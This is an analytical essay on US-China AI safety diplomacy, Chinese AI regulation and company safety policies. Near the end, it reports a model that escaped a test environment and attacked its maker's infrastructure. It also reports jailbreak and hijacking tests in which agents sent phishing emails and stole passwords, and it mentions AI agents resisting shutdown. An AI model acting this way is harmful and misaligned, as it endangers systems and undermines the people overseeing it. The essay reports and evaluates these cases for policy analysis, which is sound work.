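Many Americans see no conflict between restricting chips and working with China on safety. Amodei himself thinks the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons for terrorism. During the Cold War, the United States embargoed advanced technology exports to the Soviet Union and still signed nuclear arms treaties with it.

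This argument works well for dangers that have little to do with who has more computing power. China loses nothing in the race if it warns Washington about an escaped model or helps keep pathogen designs out of chatbots. The argument is weaker for a limit on the pace of AI, because the two sides would be negotiating about the same thing that the controls restrict. When Washington and Moscow capped their long-range missiles in 1972, their arsenals were roughly comparable, so neither had to accept being far behind. A cap on AI in 2026 would have locked in an American lead.

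Some Americans who want a deal accept this. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), written with the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that China will never sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States use the threat of throttling Chinese AI to get a deal that binds both countries. The United States could then trade away its chip controls. Amodei relies on the controls to make a slowdown safe, so he has much less reason to give them up. Beijing might prefer this bargain to his plan, but it would still be negotiating under a threat, which would confirm what it already believes about the purpose of the controls.

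#### Whether a lead makes caution affordable

The other main American reply is Amodei's own argument that a country needs a lead before it can be careful without falling behind. If this is right, chip controls make everyone safer, including people in China, because the danger from an escaped American model would not be limited to the United States.

The size of the lead needed depends on how much caution is needed. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the American blog Astral Codex Ten, looks at proposed rules that would make companies publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can hack infrastructure or help make biological weapons. Following these rules would cost very little compared with training a model. A lead of a few weeks would be enough to make up for them, so they are a poor argument for holding China back by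 years.

Lifland is at the other extreme. He and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. By their estimate, no realistic chip policy could provide enough time, and the United States would need the cooperation that the controls make harder to get. The case for a lead is most convincing between these extremes, if a delay of several months to two years would make the difference. Amodei's estimate of the delay that would help falls in that range.

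A lead also makes people safer only if the leading country uses it to be more cautious. The United States was ahead in September 2026, and Bessent still said it could not pause. From China's side, it is hard to see why a longer lead would change his mind.

Bauschard, who writes an American newsletter on AI and education, adds that Amodei's reasoning leaves out what China might do while it falls behind. Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window." Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. This is speculation, but a strategy that relies on a long lead has to allow for it.

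### How the two suspicions feed each other

International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a fight. The argument over Amodei's essay fits the pattern. Bessent assumed that China would not pause. Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to chips so that the United States could slow down without being overtaken. Chinese officials and newspapers took the restrictions as proof that the slowdown was meant to contain China, and attacked the whole plan. Americans who had expected China to refuse saw the attack as confirmation. On the day of the foreign ministry's reply, the American commentator Noah Smith wrote that China still needed to be made "properly scared" of AI.

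Anger at the plan is poor evidence that Beijing is unafraid of AI, since distrust of Amodei is enough to explain it. Chinese observers make a similar mistake when they treat American support for chip controls as a sign of insincerity. An American executive would support the controls whether he feared that a careless rival would cause a catastrophe or only wanted to keep his market.

Guo had also called for all parties to work together, which Americans missed if they noticed only the word "fearmongering." The next day Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. Such remarks are weak evidence of fear because they commit no one to anything, but they show that people close to the Chinese government could resent Amodei's plan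 and still want to talk.

China's precautions have a similar effect in America. American controls give China a reason to make its own chips, and Chen Yixin, the security minister, wanted more domestic technology. An American official can read this policy as a sign that China is determined to win and that the controls should be tighter. Chinese open-weight models also spread Chinese technology in places where American rules have little reach. In September Bessent said that the United States needed more open-source models to counter them. If it builds them, there will be more models in circulation that nobody can recall, although both governments say they worry about control.

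Hostile language makes this distrust worse. In a reader's letter that The Straits Times published as *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser doubted that China would join talks after Amodei had called it authoritarian and a "grave danger." The letter mentions a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The study was about public opinion, not political leaders, but an American president would have to defend any deal to the public.

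Better understanding would not remove the whole conflict. Lizzi Lee says each government wants to keep the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it, and each would want this even if it were certain of the other's good faith on safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames this competition for holding up an international framework for safe AI.

Even the Americans most eager for an agreement plan hostile measures in case talks fail. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to reach a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down. A planner in Beijing who reads that proposal has to prepare for American efforts to slow China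 down as well as for a deal.

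## Whether the people who speak can commit the Chinese state

Diplomats can do little about this distrust unless they can speak for the people who sent them, and Americans who have followed the AI talks often doubt that the Chinese diplomats can. The doubt dates from a one-day meeting in Geneva in 2024, the two governments' first on AI.

### Seven hours in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their experts should talk, and the meeting took place on 14 May 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a hotel.

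The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Its leaders were Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. (Chhabra later joined Anthropic and argued for chip controls before the Senate on its behalf.) Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), its members came from the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator, the state economic planning agency and the office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, through which the Party coordinates foreign policy.

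Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says the Americans brought technical experts to the meeting to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. China-US Focus also says the Chinese representatives tried to reverse American limits on technology transfers. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting "a mismatch" for much the same reason, though it describes the subject as military uses of AI. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants, so it is hard to see what either delegation could have promised about weapons.

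After the talks, each government published an account that included its own complaint and left out the other's. The American statement, which did not mention chips, called the talks "candid and constructive" and said the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC." In the Chinese account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, China said it wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance and recorded a "stern stance" on American restrictions. That account did not mention misuse.

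An American who had come to discuss dangerous models could take the protest about chips as proof that Beijing cared more about trade. After hearing a government that was withholding chips complain of misuse, a Chinese diplomat could decide that Washington had only wanted to air its complaints. Chinese state media drew that conclusion within days. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* cited observers who praised China's responsible attitude and blamed Washington's "obsession" with competition for getting in the way.

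The American complaint about who attended is only partly fair. Chhabra and Center were not AI researchers; a commentary by Lucero for Project Syndicate describes them as officials who worked mainly on emerging technology policy. The Chinese delegation also included the regulator that writes China's AI rules, so it may well have had some expertise that the diplomats in charge did not use. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing put diplomats in charge because it saw the AI talks, like earlier climate talks, as one way to steady the whole relationship, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If that is right, Beijing sent Yang because of what it wanted from the meeting, and the choice is weak evidence about whether anyone in Beijing feared AI.

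Ryan Hass, a former White House official who now directs the China centre at Brookings, calls the Biden administration's attempt at talks "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda because nobody had done the diplomatic groundwork. His criticism applies to Washington at least as much as to Beijing.

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now studies AI safety, notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that both governments may want to talk and do nothing, for motives such as adding an item to a thin list of summit results or delaying binding rules. A government with such motives would find a delegation without authority convenient, because the delegation could listen for seven hours without committing the government to anything.

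### Who could have said yes

Yang could take an American request home from Geneva and recommend an answer, but he controlled neither the internet regulator nor the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and which commands the armed forces. The regulator could have enforced a promise that no Chinese company would release a model before testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, since companies must file their models with it before a public launch. A promise about nuclear weapons would have been a matter for the commission.

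The presence of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission's office complicates this picture a little. Xi heads that commission too, and its office can make ministries comply in a way that another ministry cannot. Someone from the office may have attended so that the leadership would get its own report of the meeting. That would mean the leadership was interested, but not that anyone at the meeting could make a decision.

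Chhabra and Center were closer to the president than Yang was to Xi, but they could not commit the next president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department's envoy post survived the change of administration in 2025. A Chinese official who doubted in May 2024 that the Americans could speak for their state would have felt vindicated within a year. Judging by Geneva, the American delegation's commitments would have lapsed first, though Americans usually raise the problem of authority about the Chinese side.

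### What the presidents agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the one result that people sometimes credit to the Geneva talks, but it came from the presidents themselves. Asia Society, writing before the talks resumed in 2026, called it the only concrete understanding the two countries had reached on AI.

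Singer thinks Geneva failed to deliver meaningful progress. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* is more positive, crediting the Geneva dialogue with producing the Lima agreement in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The order of events is consistent with either view. Kimmel mentions a separate working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, which may have done more of the preparation. In any case, only the leaders could adopt a sentence about nuclear weapons, even if officials prepared it.

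Both countries still accept the Lima statement. The White House announced it, and Chinese policy scholars have since treated it as a settled consensus to build on. Sun Chenghao, who works at Tsinghua University's security studies centre, wants to extend it to Britain, France and Russia. He also points to a gap in it. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so a machine might still sort the warnings and rank the options for the person who decides. The Lima promise probably didn't require either side to give up much, since no one has shown that either military wanted to let an AI launch a missile. It is good evidence that Xi can commit China to a statement about AI, but little evidence about whether he would commit it to one that required giving up something important.

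### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments did not discuss AI risks officially again until 2026. Before China's leaders agreed to those talks, Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos in January for the official dialogue to resume, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Outsiders cannot tell whether these experts helped change the leadership's mind or were saying in public what they already knew officials would welcome.

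Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, China's foreign ministry spokesman, said the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, and Trump sounded unsure whether he wanted a dialogue. When a Fox News interviewer asked him about guardrails, he said it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other," then added that "we want to have some guardrails."

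Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite. He spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, and said talks could begin within four to eight weeks. Beijing did not confirm his timetable, and the talks did not begin on time. Sixteen weeks later, on 3 September, Xiao (2026) was still remarking in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* on how long the two countries had gone without official talks.

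In May, the Chinese government put the agreement on the official record through a spokesman whose words bind his ministry, while the American president expressed doubts on television. Someone who had seen only those two statements would probably have worried more about Washington's sincerity than Beijing's. But the Chinese announcement did not say what the talks would cover or who would attend, so it did not commit Beijing to much.

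### New York and Washington, September 2026

Officials finally discussed AI the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. Bessent worked there on a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry called the discussion the "first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultation mechanism and said follow-up work would stay within that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

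The foreign ministry had led in Geneva and announced the new dialogue in May, but by September the commerce ministry was describing AI as part of its own negotiations. This was a notable change for an American who wonders which Chinese officials have authority over AI. Trade negotiators have some advantages, since they meet often, report to leaders who care about the outcome, and are used to signing agreements.

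But the trade channel is also where China asks for chips. Singer argues that Washington should reject any bargain that relaxes export controls in return for promises on safety. Kimmel wants export controls left to the economic talks so that they do not take over the safety talks. Keeping the two subjects apart is much harder when the same negotiators handle both in one weekend. Washington also chose this arrangement, since the Treasury led the American side.

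Seth Center appeared on American public radio on 22 September, the day before Xi's visit began. In *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon (2026) introduce him as a former negotiator with doubts about the meeting.

The summit itself produced two official texts that match almost word for word. Both governments said that they were establishing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, as well as a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes the two passages, and the differences are small enough to list:

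- The White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. The Chinese text kept "AI."
- The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026." The Chinese text said "in November 2026."

The matching texts are the best sign so far that the two bureaucracies can negotiate wording on AI and then stand by it. The difference over the name is trivial, but it shows how an official account can go wrong. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. China published its own version a day later without it. Either Xi agreed to a word that his government then ignored, or the White House announced an agreement that did not exist.

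### Did the November round take place?

Nobody outside the two governments seems to know whether the November round took place. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent had said the countries had launched a new dialogue on AI. He could have meant that officials had met, or he could have been describing the September agreement again. By early December neither government was known to have published a date for the round, a list of participants or a result.

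The silence about the AI dialogue is more noticeable because China publicized its trade talks. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the Board of Trade, a body the presidents set up in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The Chinese commerce ministry announced this within a week and said that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. If the AI dialogue had met and gone well, one would expect a similar announcement. Still, the officials may have met quietly, since cyberattacks are a more sensitive subject than agriculture.

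A delay to the round would not show which side was responsible, because this time both governments had named the month. The timetable that failed in May was Bessent's, and Beijing had never endorsed it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

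China's published account contains no such agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and to keep AI under human control. Xi has used that formula since 2023, and the summary attributes it to him alone. It does not mention weapons or armies in connection with AI. It does report a joint decision to draw up an "action plan" for strategic stability, so Xinhua was willing to report agreements.

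Bessent left the scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first would apply to a drone that picks its own target, but the second would allow that drone as long as a person had ordered the attack it was part of. The difference is likely to matter a great deal to the militaries on both sides.

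Xi may have agreed in conversation to something his staff did not want to publish before the military had approved the wording. Beijing may have kept quiet because it was annoyed that Washington had tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting. Or Bessent may have mistaken Xi's usual sentence about human control for a promise about war, which is plausible given the "super intelligence" episode in September. Until the two governments publish the same sentence, as they did about the dialogue in September, Shenzhen is much weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment than Lima was.

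Everything of substance on the official record came from a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. This fits the common American view that only Xi can commit China on AI, but no American delegation below the level of the president has settled anything on AI with China either.

### Experts who cannot sign anything

While the governments were not talking, unofficial meetings multiplied. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, counted 12 series of such talks between China and the West, according to Kimmel. The participants have agreed on far more than the diplomats have.

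The International Dialogues on AI Safety went furthest. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, signed a statement on red lines for AI. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. At a later meeting in Venice the group proposed that countries prepare together for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025 it asked for red lines that outsiders could verify. Yet the officials who met in Geneva two months after the Beijing statement did not issue even a joint statement of their own. The scientists' agreement on the very dangers the American delegation wanted to discuss made no visible difference to what the Chinese delegation was prepared to say.

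Brookings and Tsinghua have run a less public series on AI and national security for about seven years. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a round in Dubai in November 2025 with more than 30 participants. The speakers included Da Wei, who directs the Tsinghua centre, and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. The experts worked on a way to sort AI risks into tiers, compared what each side means by "loss of control", and rehearsed two scenarios, one about threats from non-state actors and the other about AI systems that behave inconsistently. They also discussed what should follow from the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. Some of this is the groundwork that Hass found missing in Geneva.

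Sceptics ask what such meetings are for if nobody there can decide anything. R. David Edelman, an American participant in the Brookings series who used to work in government, agrees that participants can't make decisions. He told Hass that experts can explore ideas because governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. He said officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study, but can take up whatever they find useful. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, spoke to DefenseScoop (2024) before unofficial talks in Thailand, held the same month as those in Geneva. He valued the Thailand talks because people could speak more openly there than their governments could.

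#### Optimists and negotiators

Kimmel asked two small groups to rate twelve possible subjects for official AI talks. One group was seven former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other was six people from unofficial talks and AI safety work. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but they differed on whether it was feasible. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every subject.

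Kimmel's sample is only thirteen people, found mostly through his own contacts, so it cannot represent anyone else. The gap between the former officials and the participants in unofficial talks is still suggestive, because one would expect it if Chinese experts agree readily and Chinese officials do not. But the former officials may have become pessimistic in talks about trade or Taiwan that had nothing to do with AI, and people who expect unofficial talks to fail probably don't volunteer for them.

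#### Spies in the room

Some Americans also object to these meetings because they suspect that China sends intelligence officers, or people who report to them. The suspicion has some basis in how China organises its think tanks. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's most respected foreign policy institutes and a regular host of foreign scholars, is attached to the Ministry of State Security.

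Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, defends official talks on the grounds that Washington gathers information from them too. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her as saying that dialogue is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its failures and vulnerabilities. Unofficial talks would also inform Americans, and Beijing learns from dialogue as well. Singer, who convenes unofficial talks, suggests that in official exchanges on testing the two sides can compare how they organise tests of dangerous models, but should not reveal how they try to extract sensitive data from a model or share specialist biological knowledge that might add to the danger. The same limits would suit talks between scientists.

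Critics tend to miss that a link to the security ministry can also help researchers reach its officials. A professor with no connections may agree completely with an American but have no way to tell anyone in power. In May 2026 the institute attached to the ministry published an essay warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Four months later Chen Yixin, the minister, left loss of control off his own list of risks, so he evidently did not adopt the institute's view. But if an American wanted a warning about loss of control to reach Chen, the institute's researchers would be better placed to pass it on than most of the scientists who already agree.

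### How to recognise a delegation with authority

A speaker's high rank would be some evidence that they can commit the Chinese state. Yang was a department head, while a vice premier could instruct several ministries at once. But rank alone can mislead, because a vice premier may just read out a prepared text and leave.

An American would learn more by checking whether the delegation fits the promise under discussion. Talks on the release of dangerous models need someone from the internet regulator with permission to bargain, and talks on weapons need someone from the Central Military Commission with the same permission. Washington would need to match them, with Pentagon officials for weapons and probably advisers from the AI companies for testing. If the Chinese team could accept a change in the wording overnight, after one call to Beijing, it would show authority that job titles can't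 prove.

The remaining evidence appears only after the talks. A delegation had authority if its government then publishes the same text as the other side, holds the next meeting in the month it named, and sends instructions to the ministries or companies that have to carry out the promise. After the September summit, both governments published the same text. The next round was due in November, but nobody has yet shown that it took place.

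Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If both governments then publish one sentence on military AI, Bessent's account of Shenzhen will look accurate, and the Chinese military will have had to accept the wording. If only the Americans mention the subject, Beijing will have passed up a second chance to confirm what Bessent says Xi agreed to.

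## Whether Chinese regulators and companies act on the statements

China can regulate its own companies without an agreement with the United States, so its conduct at home is a better guide to its concern than its diplomats' promises. Chinese officials already review AI services before the public can use them, and American federal law has no general equivalent. Sceptics and optimists disagree about how far this review and the companies' own precautions address the dangers that Xi and his advisers describe.

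### What a company must do before launch

The main duty comes from interim rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. They apply to services that are open to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion, which in practice covers nearly every chatbot. The company goes through roughly these steps:

1. It checks its training data and its model's answers against the national security standard, and writes up the results as a security assessment.
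2. It sends the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, together with its blocked keywords and test questions.
3. Provincial officials try the model themselves and can ask for changes.
4. The regulator's national office reviews the application and, if satisfied, adds the service to a public list. A company that builds on a model already on the list usually only has to register with the provincial office.

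A separate rule requires the company to register the algorithm behind the service. The pass marks below come from the 2024 security requirements, and the national standard in force since November 2025 keeps their basic design.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent acceptable |
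| Answers to questions from the test bank | 1,000 questions | 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 percent refused |

The last test includes ordinary questions about Chinese history, culture and politics, so companies can't pass by making a model refuse everything sensitive.

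The test bank has to cover all 31 risks in the standard. Eight come under socialist values, a heading that includes subversion and separatism but also terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, seven concern harm to individuals, such as breaches of privacy, and five concern commercial wrongs, such as stealing trade secrets. The other two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in services where mistakes matter most, such as medicine. None of the 31 concerns a model's ability to design a pathogen, break into a network or resist being switched off.

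The pass marks would be too lenient for those dangers anyway. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That may be tolerable for insults or errors, but even one correct recipe for a pathogen would be too many.

The rules also exempt AI that a company does not offer to the public. A Chinese laboratory could use a powerful model for months to write its own code and design its successor without filing anything. Many American researchers worry most about this kind of internal use. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China’s Growing AI Oversight* (2025) reports that researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba also criticized the rules, finding the filing system opaque and exemptions for open-source AI potentially risky without proper monitoring.

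### The framework for larger dangers

The AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, includes bioweapons and loss of control. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the internet regulator orchestrated the framework's release and uses the committee's updates to keep its influence over AI policy. The law firm Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* points out that the first version was non-binding guidance. A developer could therefore have ignored its advice on loss of control without breaking any rule.

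Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* says that the update kept the structure of the first version, refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading them. A more recent framework, which Samm Sacks described in November 2026, covers AI agents that resist being switched off. Chinese officials are therefore updating their guidance to keep up with safety researchers' concerns, but the tests a company must pass still deal with content.

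Part of the framework's advice could soon become a legal duty if a mandatory standard includes a test for dangerous capabilities. TC260 now has a working group on AI security with 89 members, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and of Amazon's cloud business. At its first meeting, the group discussed eight proposals for new standards, and the programme included two projects for mandatory standards, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*.

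### Lenient enforcement, with campaigns

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in 2024 that China's AI rules look stricter than they are. The government regulates AI companies, but it also funds them, buys from them and wants them to catch up with American rivals, so it has good reason to be lenient. The 2023 rules support her argument. The draft required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, but the final text only asked them to take effective steps to improve it. Zhang also warned that the leniency could end abruptly. Chinese regulators left the big internet platforms mostly alone for years, then cracked down on them in late 2020.

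The regulator has become more active since then, mostly through campaigns. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. By June it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, removing over 960,000 pieces of content and penalising about 3,700 accounts. The targets included apps that undress people in photographs, tools that clone voices without consent, and services that had skipped the filing. The campaign shows that the regulator can act on a large scale, but it would not have targeted a model that was very good at hacking.

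Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 address AI and expand enforcement, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*. Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* (2025) finds that they raise the maximum penalties, but that the regulator often first interviews a company and gives it a chance to fix the problem. Much of the enforcement may therefore happen in private. A lack of public penalties for unsafe models is weaker evidence of neglect in China than in a country where regulators usually act publicly.

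Zhang's account still fits China's regulation of the largest risks better than its regulation of content. There is no publicly known case of a Chinese regulator blocking a model because it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

### What 17 companies promised

The pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 goes beyond the legal tests. The companies promised to red-team their models for severe threats, be open about what their frontier models can and cannot do, and build organisations for managing risk. The text is close to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) commented on the Chinese pledge a month after it was signed.

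CnAISDA reissued the Chinese pledge in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was missing from the second round. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written by researchers who had studied CnAISDA, found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them and that compliance elsewhere was "patchy."

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for safety disclosures for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), 31 of the models had a published safety result that could be matched to them, and only nine had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813. Many of the 857 must have been small or early models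 that posed no serious danger, and most of the companies' early releases came before anyone had made a pledge. Still, a company that took its promise of openness seriously would have published more.

Some Chinese companies have tested their models without announcing it. In September 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, with no details of its scope or timing. Experts it quoted said Chinese companies keep such results private to avoid damaging market confidence while the authorities are alert to AI threats. American companies have the opposite incentive, because publishing risk reports helps them raise money. Secret testing doesn't fulfil the promise to be open, even if it fulfils the promise to red-team.

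### DeepSeek's new rules for itself

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, the clearest sign of change in a Chinese company. The summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek will still release open-weight models, but a model approved for its website no longer qualifies automatically for download.

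ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains how the policy works. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones, separately for each of the four dangers:

- At level L1 the model is weaker than the best open-weight model already available. DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures.
- At L2 it matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the model without its filters, consider a phased release and get approval from an ethics committee.
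- At L3 it matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can release it only if analysis shows a documented safety margin below its red lines.

A model with average overall ability can therefore reach L3 by being unusually good at biology. The tests without filters matter because the filters on DeepSeek's servers aren't included with the downloaded weights.

DeepSeek's risk management policy gives the company a lot of discretion, because it relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits and does not promise publication of the full analysis for the most dangerous models. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says the ethics committee is made up of staff from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. The report also expresses doubt about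 whether any AI company will keep such promises once safety conflicts with profit.

Another weakness is that L1 depends on what other companies do. If a rival released a dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one under its easiest procedure. This has some justification, because the second model would add little to the existing danger. But if every Chinese developer adopted the same rule, one careless release would loosen the requirements for all of them.

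The policy is still more meaningful than the 2024 pledge because outsiders can check part of it. DeepSeek says its future model cards, the documents published with its models, will describe the risks it evaluated and why it decided to release each model. The policy also draws on red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It is rare to be able to trace a leading Chinese company's rules to the work of safety researchers.

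MiniMax, a rival, has gone further by restricting some abilities in the public version of its new M4 model, according to Ma (2026) in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, published by the state-run Global Times. MiniMax says that in its own tests, M4 broke published encryption schemes, escaped from a test environment and attacked the company's infrastructure. MiniMax plans to give the restricted abilities to a few approved research institutions in China.

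A company that withholds an ability customers would pay for gives up revenue, so withholding it is better evidence of concern than a pledge. But a government that wanted to keep a hacking tool for its own use might also prefer that the company withhold it from customers. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos raised similar questions about who should have such a tool.

### What outside tests have found

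The most detailed government tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, which also administers the chip export controls. President Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When CAISI published its first results on DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI's technical work may still be sound, but Lutnick clearly wanted this result.

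NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones across 19 benchmarks. Evaluators sent overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of the requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

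By July 2026 the picture was more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) that was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's staff wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as help with sabotage, and sent them both as written and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. But it never refused when given ten tasks that involved building attacks on software without an obviously malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The biology test measured how readily and fully a model answered, not whether its answers were correct.

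The comparison was uneven in that CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, but used the American ones with their developers' filters switched on. This is reasonable for judging what a criminal could obtain, but it makes Z.ai look less careful than it may be on its own website. The results also reflect Z.ai's decision to release its weights, since a company that does this knows its filters won't apply to downloaded copies.

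One of CAISI's tests shows how much the regulator affects what companies do. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. Chinese regulators presumably test mostly in Chinese. If companies fix what the regulator checks and leave much else unchanged, requiring tests for biological or cyber misuse would probably make Chinese models safer quite quickly.

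#### Grades for companies

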